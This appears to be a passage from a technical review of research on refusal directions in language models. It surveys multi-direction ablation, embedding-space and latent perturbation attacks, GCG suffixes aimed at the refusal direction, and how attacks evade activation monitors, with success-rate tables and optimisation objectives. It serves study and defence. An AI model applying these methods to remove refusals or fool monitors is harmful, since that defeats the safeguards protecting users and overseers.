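In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) doubt that refusal directions should be orthogonal. They suspect that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space, and that several similar directions describe this region better than one does.

Piras and colleagues used a self-organising map to find such directions. This is an old method for summarising a cloud of data with a small grid of points. It repeatedly picks a data point and moves the closest grid point and its neighbours in the grid towards it, so the grid gradually spreads over the cloud. They fitted 16 grid points to the activations of harmful prompts and subtracted the mean harmless activation from each, which gave 16 candidate directions. They prove that with a single grid point the method comes arbitrarily close to the ordinary mean, so difference-in-means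 is a special case.

An automated search then picked the sets of two to seven directions that worked best together. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for five of the eight models on the 159 HarmBench requests that Arditi and colleagues also used.

| Model | No attack | One direction (difference-in-means) | Two directions | Best set of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
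| Llama-3 8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B with a defence | 0.0 | 5.0 | 16.4 | 25.8 |

The Mistral model had received extra training that redirects its activations on harmful requests. On Llama-2 7B, removing all seven directions also shrank the distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests from 8.82 to 2.18.

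Several directions clearly worked better than one in this comparison, but the single-direction figures look too low. Piras and colleagues got 0% on Llama-2 7B and say they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported. On Llama 3 8B they got 15.1%, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues got 79.7% with the same kind of direction, though on other requests and with another judge. Piras and colleagues' results differed even for the unedited Qwen 7B, which complied 43.4% of the time, compared with 7.0% in Arditi and colleagues' test.

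Piras and colleagues also chose the single direction by how much it lowered the probability of refusal phrases, but chose the sets of directions by measured attack success over as many as 512 trials. Some of the sets' advantage over the single direction may come from this longer search.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the Qwen3 reasoning models. Winninger trained a non-linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and took the directions along which its output changed fastest. On Qwen3-8B, removing the difference-in-means direction led to harmful answers 7% of the time. Removing one, three and five of the classifier's directions led to harmful answers 20%, 62% and 73% of the time. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on this model, so the increase wasn't just a result of general damage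 to the model.

Single-direction results from Yamaguchi and colleagues and from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* contradict Winninger's conclusion that one direction is not enough for the larger reasoning models. On Qwen3-14B, his difference-in-means edit reached only 6%, compared with 91% in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. The tests used different prompts and judges, but a gap this large suggests that his single directions were poor estimates, as Dang and Ngo's uncorrected last-layer directions were.

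Winninger also added each of his top five directions to Qwen3-8B's activations on harmless prompts. Only the strongest reliably caused refusals. The second caused some before the output turned to nonsense, and the other three did little or nothing. Directions that help to stop refusals when removed may therefore be unable to cause them when added.

### Many representations, one control

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests most directly whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some categories involved harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others involved requests that a model declines because they are incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities, or because they treat it as human. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4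 and 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Adding these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The researchers used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. On Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless prompts. Adding directions this strongly could hide differences between them, but the researchers saw the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts when they added the directions more weakly. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests on Qwen 7B, which left refusals at around 50%.

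The directions did change the wording of the responses. Pushing along the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced responses stressing that it is not a person, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that were no longer refused, for four of the 11 directions and for one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories.

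| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A single direction could thus stop most refusals of every kind, provided that it came from a varied set of prompts. One likely reason is that a direction from hate-speech prompts also encodes the topic of hate speech, whereas a mixture averages the topics out and keeps what the refusals share. (The paper also says that safety refusals collapsed after removal of the safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with the table's first row.)

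To find what the refusals share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active across many categories of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few. Each category's direction was a different mixture of these shared and specific features, which explains how the directions can point different ways and still have similar effects when added to the model's activations.

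It also suggests why adding a direction and removing one behave differently. Adding a direction can cause a refusal by activating just one of the routes that lead to it, but an edit meant to prevent refusals has to block every route that a prompt might use. The paper cites work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, which would make blocking even harder.

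Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, introduced the term steering dimension and tried to measure it. A behaviour has steering dimension $t$ if control over it improves as the subspace used for steering grows to $t$ dimensions and then levels off. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions and tested both adding and removing them. They counted incoherent answers as failures to avoid mistaking damage to the model for control over its behaviour.

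They compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Safety refusal, the ordinary response to a harmful request, had a steering dimension of one in both models. Adding a single direction caused nearly as many refusals as adding five, and removing a single direction stopped the models from refusing, even when an instruction told them to refuse harmful requests. Several different single directions worked, which is consistent with the cones Wollschläger and colleagues described.

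Even five dimensions did not reliably control general refusal, where the model declined a harmless request, such as one to explain nuclear fission, because an instruction told it to refuse everything. Removing these dimensions from Llama hardly reduced refusals, and removing them from Qwen made its answers incoherent. The safety direction did little to stop this kind of refusal either.

Wang and colleagues' results are less conclusive about general refusal. They took the safety directions from activations at the end of a prompt, but took the general refusal directions from the end of a finished answer, where activations may reflect that the model has already refused rather than that it is about to. A better subspace of five or fewer dimensions might exist. Refusing when instructed to is also arguably instruction-following, which could involve much more of the model.

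For safety refusals, the two sides are therefore compatible. A model can represent many reasons for refusing and many styles of refusal, and can have several directions that work partly independently. A single well-chosen direction can still control most of the outcome, so a developer can't infer that refusal will be hard to remove from how richly the model represents it.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

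The number of directions also depends on whether researchers separate the refusal direction from the harmfulness direction, which tracks how the model judges a request rather than how it responds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* notes that information about harm may appear in earlier layers, and as early as the last token of the user's request. It also cites Zhang and Sun (2026), who split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for refusing.

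The standard recipe can't separate recognition of harm from refusal. In the usual datasets, the model recognises the harmful prompts as harmful and refuses them, and does neither for the harmless prompts, so the difference between the mean activations mixes both signals. Separating them requires prompts that involve only one of them, such as harmful requests that the model answers, or harmless requests that it refuses because they are incomplete or impossible.

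The distinction matters for any safeguard that uses activations, such as a monitor that raises an alarm when their projection onto a direction is high. If the monitor uses only the refusal direction, an attack that makes the model comply by lowering that projection also prevents the alarm, so the monitor misses the harmful requests it is meant to catch. The monitor would also raise false alarms when the model declines a harmless request for some other reason.

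A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction could still detect such an attack, unless the request is disguised so that the model no longer represents it as harmful. Reading both directions would cover more cases, and high harmfulness with low refusal would be a warning sign. But an attacker who knows about both directions could try to lower both.

### Jailbreaks that work in different ways

If attacks on refusal all worked by lowering the same projection, a classifier trained on some of them should recognise others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 attempts to jailbreak five open models, using 35 attack methods. They trained classifiers on the activation at each prompt's last token to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

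When tested on attack methods they had seen in training, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. For classifiers trained on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested on the tenth, average accuracy typically fell below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The features that predicted success for one method did not reliably predict it for another.

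Kirch and colleagues also changed activations to make a classifier predict success or failure. Changes guided by a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, affected compliance more than changes guided by a linear classifier. The researchers conclude that the relevant features are partly non-linear.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison gave the neural network an advantage. The linear method moved every activation by the same vector, while the other method computed a separate change for each activation over several steps. The linear vector also came from a classifier, and such a vector may not control refusal as well as a difference-in-means direction. The failure to generalise is the more important result for defenders, because a detector with high accuracy on known attacks may be useless against a new one. This failure is consistent with the single-direction experiments,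 because different prompts can disrupt different steps on the way to a refusal, even if an attacker with access to the activations can block the last step directly.

### Why refusal ends up in so few dimensions

One direction controls most refusals, even though they cover very different subjects. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes this to developers' training examples, in which nearly all refusals begin with the same few words.

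During training, the model compares its predicted next token with the correct one and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. For the first token $r$ of a refusal, the gradient of the error with respect to the last layer's activation is

$$\mathbf{g} = W\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{w}_r,$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ holds the model's predicted probabilities, the columns of $W$ are the output vectors for all tokens, and $\mathbf{w}_r$ is the column for token $r$. Training moves activations roughly against this gradient, and so towards $\mathbf{w}_r$. If every refusal begins with the same token, then $\mathbf{w}_r$ is the same in every example, whether the request concerns weapons or fraud, and the training signal concentrates along one direction.

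Labunets measures this concentration with the *stable rank*. For a matrix $M$ whose rows are vectors, such as activations or gradients,

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}.$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the total squared length of its rows divided by the largest amount of that total that lies along any single direction. The rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie on one line, so their stable rank is 1. The rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) have a total of 50, of which any one direction captures 25, so their stable rank is 2.

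Labunets represents the openings of refusals as a matrix with one row per refusal, containing a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 elsewhere. Labunets proves that the stable rank of this matrix is 1 divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. For 80 refusals, the stable rank is 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if they use 16 openings equally often. Whether this variety reaches the model's activations has to be measured, because the other term in the gradient and the earlier layers can reduce it.

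Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public checkpoints from different stages of its training. He took single small training steps on refusals and recorded how the activations moved. The movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, close to that of the model's existing refusal activations when those are measured from the mean activation on harmless prompts. At a middle layer, the main axis of movement had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. This match is only partial, but training on non-refusals moved activations the opposite way along roughly the same axis.

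He then kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired them with refusals drawn from 1 to 16 different openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the gradients. The stable rank also roughly doubled as the gradients propagated back from the last layer to the middle one. In another test, he selected prompts whose recorded responses had more varied openings. The activations on these prompts had a higher stable rank, and ablation reduced refusals slightly less. This result is weaker evidence because the selected prompts may also differ in subject.

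In the most direct test, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, and compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and ablation removed fewer refusals. The largest drop in refusal rate from ablation at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

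Because only the refusals changed and the questions stayed the same, this experiment supports a causal link between varied openings and resistance to ablation. However, the experiment was small, used harmless questions, and tested only one model with a billion parameters. Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts he tested it on, which favours the attacker, so the remaining resistance was not simply a failure to generalise to new prompts.

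However, he did not test attackers who remove several directions, and he says that varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence. If varied openings spread refusal from one direction over three or four, an attacker could use a method like that of Piras and colleagues, which removed up to seven.

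## Attacks that optimise embeddings and hidden activations directly

The attacks described so far start from a direction estimated from examples. An attacker with the weights can skip that step and search for any change to the model's embeddings or hidden activations that makes it comply. An embedding-space attack changes the vectors that enter the first layer, and a latent perturbation changes activations deeper in the model.

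### Why vectors are easier to search than text

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing text-search methods on Vicuna, an open chat model. The methods made it produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time. But they also failed in cases where a working input was known to exist, so the low success rate is weak evidence of Vicuna's safety. Models that also accept images were easy to attack by adjusting the pixels.

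Pixels and embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient, adjusting all the values slightly at each step. With text, the attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps will help.

Vectors also give the attacker far more to control than tokens do. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares the two in bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, while a vector of 512 16-bit numbers holds 8,192 bits. In a small model with 70 million parameters, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate one output token. When he changed activations instead, he had to control only about 1/24 of one token's vector. Relative to the size of the space the attacker controlled, though, the two attacks were equally strong to within a factor of two. The advantage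 therefore seems to come from how much the attacker controls rather than from any special weakness of activations.

Much of this advantage disappears when the vectors have to stay close to real tokens. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that, in an attack on a model trained to follow steering towards chosen concepts, freely optimised input vectors left only 28% of the steering effect. Mixtures of real tokens removed little of the effect, and replacing each mixture with its main token removed none of it. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this obstacle the "projection gap". Prompts optimised as vectors often stop working when each vector is rounded to the nearest token.

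### The objective and the size limit

Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the embeddings of a harmful request and $y$ the opening of a reply that agrees to it. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that makes this opening likely:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \; -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid \mathbf{e}, \boldsymbol{\delta}, y_{<t}) \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

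Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the opening, given the tokens before it. If the opening has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 each, the sum is 4.6. If the perturbation raises both probabilities to 0.9, the sum falls to 0.2. The attacker targets only the opening because a model that has begun a compliant response usually continues it. The perturbation can change the request's embeddings or consist of extra vectors placed after them. A latent attack instead adds the perturbation to the activations at a chosen layer.

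The limit $\varepsilon$ comes from research on image recognition, where it keeps an altered picture looking the same to a person. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that an attacker who alters embeddings doesn't need this limit, because people don't look at embeddings.

A limit on perturbation length is still useful for measuring robustness. The new prompt in the earlier two-number example had a projection of 4.8 on the refusal direction. Suppose one model refuses whenever the projection is above 3 and another whenever it is above 1. The attacker needs a perturbation of length 1.8 against the first and 3.8 against the second. Only the first model fails under a limit of 2, but both fail if there is no limit, so the test no longer shows that the second is more robust.

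*CLEAR* (2026) reports such a test on Gemma. With a small limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the push, latent attacks at three depths succeeded 47%, 35% and 22% of the time against an ordinary safety-tuned version, and 0%, 7.1% and 18.4% of the time against the paper's own defence, which is meant to act only on risky requests. Such figures are hard to compare across studies because activations differ in length between models and layers, so the same $\varepsilon$ can be a tiny push in one place and a large one in another.

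### An early demonstration on open models

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked four open models: the chat models Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier built on Llama 2. They optimised separate vectors for each harmful request, with no limit on the vectors' size, and read the model's replies during optimisation. On every model, at least 99.4% of requests produced at least one reply without a refusal phrase.

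The attack took nine steps on average to produce an agreeing reply, which Schwinn and colleagues report is four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks. Text attacks are slower, but their output is more useful because anyone can type it into a model that a company serves.

The success rate also depends on counting every reply generated during the attack. In one comparison, it fell from 100% to 68.5% when only the first reply that began with the target opening was counted. Because a phrase search can count nonsense as compliance, the researchers also ran a toxicity classifier, which gave significantly higher scores under attack for every model except Vicuna. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

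A single set of vectors could also work for many requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set on a quarter of their requests and tested it on the rest. It succeeded 93.6% of the time on Llama 2 after 90 optimisation steps, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning the model's weights for 50 steps. Like Arditi and colleagues' weight edit, these vectors worked on requests the attacker had not prepared for, but they left the weights unchanged.

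The same attack can test *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A version of Llama 2 trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books answered 3.6% of 55 questions about them correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Under the best attack, the correct answer appeared at least once for 30.9% of the questions, although the opening the attack optimised for never contained it.

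This nearly closes the gap, but the attacked model had many attempts at each question, while the other two had one. Sampling 100 varied answers from the unlearned model without any attack recovered 27.8%. The knowledge was clearly still in the model, and repeated sampling could account for most of the recovery. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, the attack raised the overlap between the unlearned model's answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

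### Perturbing the layers in between

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved the attack to intermediate layers. They gave 12 open models 100 harmful requests and perturbed one layer at a time while the model wrote its reply. One version of the attack added a random vector, and another added a vector computed in a single step from the gradient for a harmful opening.

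The table gives success rates in percent. "Any layer" is the share of requests for which the attack worked on at least one layer, and "worst layer" is the success rate at the most vulnerable layer. Base models have not been trained as chat models.

| Model | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer | Random, worst layer | Gradient, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 96 | 100 | 55 | 73 |
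| Qwen-2.5-7B chat | 89 | 100 | 45 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 99 | 99 | 69 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 96 | 99 | 41 | 82 |

The any-layer figures overstate how vulnerable the models are. A model with 28 layers gives the attacker 28 attempts at each request, and the language model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies, independently at each layer, 95% of requests would count as successes even if every reply were harmless. The chat models had very low success rates before the attack, so the judge probably handles plain refusals well, but it may misjudge garbled replies more often.

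The worst-layer figures are more informative. On the Llama chat model, the gradient raised success from 41% to 82%, while random vectors scored 42%, 56% and 65% in three repeats.

The perturbations that Gu and colleagues call small are as long as the activations they are added to, so the description is misleading. The lengths match because Gu and colleagues rescaled each vector to give its entries the same mean and spread as the activation's. A random vector of that length is usually nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by roughly 45 degrees. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), random perturbations shorter than the activation left refusals unchanged, while one of three longer ones partly broke them. The random results therefore show that large perturbations can break refusal, which is less worrying than a failure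 under small ones.

Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases, from eight of the models, in which the judge rated the original reply safe and the perturbed one unsafe. The successful perturbations clustered around certain layers. In the three smaller chat models that they later retrained, the most vulnerable layer was between a third of the way through the model and just past the middle. In the base versions of these models it was later, and in the Qwen base model it was the last layer.

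To remedy this, they briefly fine-tuned the model, adding random perturbations at the fragile layers and training it to give its original safe reply anyway. They then averaged the new weights with the old ones, using the largest share of new weights that lowered the score on a common-sense test by no more than five points. The attack figures below are averages over the worst layer and its neighbours.

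| Chat model | Attack success before → after | Share of new weights | Arithmetic score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% → 22% | 50% | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% → 9% | 50% | 91% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 28% | 10% | 82% → 79% |

Llama-3.1-8B improved least, probably because it kept only a tenth of the new weights. On HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 63% to 16% against Qwen, but by less than four percentage points against the two Llama models. Gu and colleagues measured these gains against random perturbations, the kind they had trained on, so the results don't show that the models would resist an attacker who uses gradients.

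### How an optimised perturbation differs from ablation

Any perturbation is the sum of a part along the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \boldsymbol{\delta}_\perp$$

Directional ablation changes an activation $\mathbf{a}$ only along the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, by exactly $-\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{a}$, which cancels the activation's projection onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. An optimised attack can change the activation both along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and orthogonally to it, in proportions that differ between requests, and the attacker doesn't need to know $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

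Attacks often move activations along the refusal direction even when they don't target it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that several kinds of text attack shifted activations, on average, opposite to this direction, far more than chance would explain. Other directions can also weaken refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%, possibly because that direction overlaps with the refusal direction.

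Overlap with the refusal direction is less likely to explain the effect of Gu and colleagues' random vectors. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction. Adding a random vector as long as the activation would therefore typically change the refusal projection by less than 2% of the activation's length. This suggests that the random vectors mostly disrupted something else, so a monitor that measures only the refusal projection could miss such an attack.

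An attack with more freedom isn't necessarily more successful. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on the same 100 requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once, for four of the six models tested, and the mean for all six.

| Model | No attack | Optimised text | Optimised embeddings | Refusal direction removed | Random noise in embeddings |
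|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 96 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 93 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 95 | 70 | 89 | 100 |
| Mean of six models | 48 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 100 |

Removing one direction worked better than optimising embeddings on all four of these models, possibly because the optimisation can make answers worse. In the Mistral row, the model answered 99% of the requests when simply asked, but only 70% with optimised embeddings. The optimisation makes an agreeing opening likely, but a model pushed into that opening may go on to write a poor answer.

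The perfect score for random noise is less remarkable than it looks, because each attempt used fresh noise and, on one model, a single request could take up to 160 attempts. The other attacks made the same change in each of 20 attempts, so repeating them added little. The noise was also sometimes large, with a length ranging from 6% to 240% of the length of the prompt's embeddings.

### Whether this attacker is realistic

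An attacker can't enter embedding vectors into a model that a company serves. Vectors optimised on another model can't be directly reused either, because different models have different embedding spaces. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls embedding-space attacks "impractical for real-world attacks", though it uses them to test robustness.

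The objection fails for open weights, because the attacker runs the model. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2023 that someone who wants malicious code or a stream of misinformation doesn't need a company's interface to get it. But that attacker could also remove the refusal direction once and reuse the edited model, so embedding-space attacks add little to the danger of publishing weights.

Some served models take in more than text. Fort notes that image inputs, and some systems that retrieve documents, feed vectors into the model without turning them into tokens first. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) optimised harmless-looking images using only the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors. Such encoders are often public even when the language model is not. An attacker using images has less freedom than one who sets the embeddings directly, because an image can produce only the vectors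 that its encoder can output.

These attacks can also be justified as a stress test. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare them to testing a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry. They used 11 attacks on each of 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Versions that were vulnerable to embedding and latent attacks also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks.

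The link between the success of these attacks and that of text attacks was weaker for a private text attack from AISI. It was also unclear when Che and colleagues tested refusal instead of unlearning, using only nine models. Their study therefore gives only weak evidence that these attacks predict how well a safeguard based on refusal will withstand text attacks.

Beyer and colleagues ran six text attacks on 33 models, which took 1,731 seconds of computing per request, and checked whether faster tests could predict the results. Embedding-space attacks took about five seconds and predicted the success rates well. But asking the harmful question directly took about a second, and with 50 or more requests it ranked the models by robustness better than the embedding-space attacks did.

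An embedding-space attack is most useful as a stress test when a developer has few test requests or wants to estimate how often text attacks would succeed. A single pass-or-fail result is less useful because attacks without a size limit nearly always succeed.

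## Text inputs optimised against a refusal direction

An attacker who can only submit text can still search for wording that lowers the projection of the model's activations onto the refusal direction. Most research on this concerns adversarial suffixes. These are strings of tokens appended to a request, and they usually look like gibberish.

### How gradients guide a search over tokens

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard search method since 2023, uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them. Let $J$ be the quantity the attacker wants to lower, $\mathbf{e}_i$ the embedding of the token now at position $i$ of the suffix, and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient of $J$ with respect to that embedding. Replacing this token with another, whose embedding is $\mathbf{e}_v$, changes $J$ by roughly

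$$\mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{e}_v - \mathbf{e}_i).$$

Suppose the gradient of $J$ is (−2, 1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 1). Swapping in a token at (2, 1) should change $J$ by −2, and one at (4, 2) should change it by −5. The second estimate is less reliable because it assumes $J$ keeps changing at the same rate over a longer distance. GCG therefore runs the model on a random sample of the promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats, as Akar (2026) explains in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*.

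Ordinary GCG has the same aim as the embedding-space attacks, so $J$ is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with an agreeing phrase. This works because safety training mostly affects the start of a reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that refusals usually begin within the first 20 tokens. In the paper's own test on 100 harmful requests, attacks that wrote more of a harmful answer for the model in advance succeeded more often.

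The attacker can instead choose a $J$ that measures the refusal direction. With $L$ layers, a set $P$ of prompt tokens and $\mathbf{a}_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at layer $l$, the broadest version is

$$J = \frac{1}{L\,|P|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i \in P}\left(\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{a}_i^{(l)}\right)^2,$$

the average squared projection over the whole prompt. The search over tokens stays the same. One possible advantage is that the direction comes from many examples, so a suffix that suppresses it may work on new requests, whereas a search for particular opening phrases may fit those phrases too closely.

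The disadvantage of optimising for a low projection is that it doesn't determine what the model writes. A target opening phrase at least makes the model start an answer, but with a projection of zero it may answer, reply irrelevantly or produce nonsense. Zero may also be the wrong target, because it can move a harmful prompt's activations past those of harmless prompts, as Marshall and colleagues found for ablation.

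### How jailbreaks affect the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested whether an ordinary adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction. They took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and 128 harmful requests that the model refused. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction for requests alone or with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level for harmless requests.

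The last token matters because the model begins its reply from there. The harmful words come earlier in the prompt, and only attention can carry information from them to the last token. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far.

Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. The suffix can only change how much information from the request reaches later tokens, not the activations of the request, because each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

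This evidence comes from one suffix and one small model, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) supports it. The paper found that GCG suffixes dominate attention at the tokens just before the reply, and that suffixes that work on more requests do this more strongly. Encouraging this effect during the search made suffixes more general, and suppressing it weakened the attack while leaving the model almost as useful. The shift in attention is therefore probably part of how these suffixes work.

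Suppressing refusal may not be the only way these suffixes work. In each of five models, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identified the attention heads that contributed most to refusal words and to agreeing words. On Llama-2 7B, GCG suffixes left the refusal head almost as active as it was on plain harmful requests, but raised the agreement head from about −2% to 98% of its level on harmless requests. This result doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that every jailbreak it tested suppresses refusal. Some suffixes may work by making agreement outweigh refusal, although measuring a single refusal head could miss a drop in others.

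*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks on 200 harmful prompts. The six jailbreaks included GCG, human-written role-play templates, persuasive rewording, and a method that reverses the order of the words. All six lowered the average cosine between the activations and the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for PAIR, one of the six attacks, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. In successful PAIR prompts, the refusal direction stayed active at a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B while the separate harmfulness direction was suppressed. Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers, which may explain the difference.

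These measurements show that jailbreaks are correlated with low projections onto the refusal direction. To test whether the relationship is causal, Coalson and Hong attacked a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received extra refusal training. The reversed-word attack lowered activation along the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. When they restored the direction while the model wrote its reply, the success rate fell to 0%. When they instead added a random vector of the same length, the success rate was 80%.

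The random control shows that the effect was specific to this direction. The result also shows that the attack left intact the later steps that lead from this direction to a refusal. It doesn't quite prove that the attack succeeded by suppressing the direction, since adding a refusal direction can make models refuse even harmless requests.

### Suppressing refusal without getting a harmful answer

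If successful jailbreaks tend to lower the refusal projection, optimising a suffix to lower it directly might make a stronger attack. Cakar, Guan and Kehe tested this on Llama-2 7B in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, published in July 2026. They optimised one suffix for each of several versions of $J$, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues computed, and tried each suffix on new harmful requests. All the searches ran for the same number of steps. The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as successful attacks under each of three judges.

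| What the search or edit targeted | No refusal phrase | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeing opening phrase (ordinary GCG) | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection at one layer and one token | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Same, but pushed below zero | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Projection at one layer, all tokens | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| Projection at all layers, one token | 76 | 0 | 0 |
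| Projection at all layers and all tokens | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Direction deleted by ablation, no suffix | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The broadest suffix removed refusal phrases from 91% of replies, nearly as many as ablation did. The HarmBench classifier judged only 1% of those replies harmful, compared with 62% after ablation. The ablation result shows that the model could produce harmful answers to these requests and that the classifier could recognise them. The suffix therefore stopped the model from using the usual refusal phrases without getting it to answer the requests.

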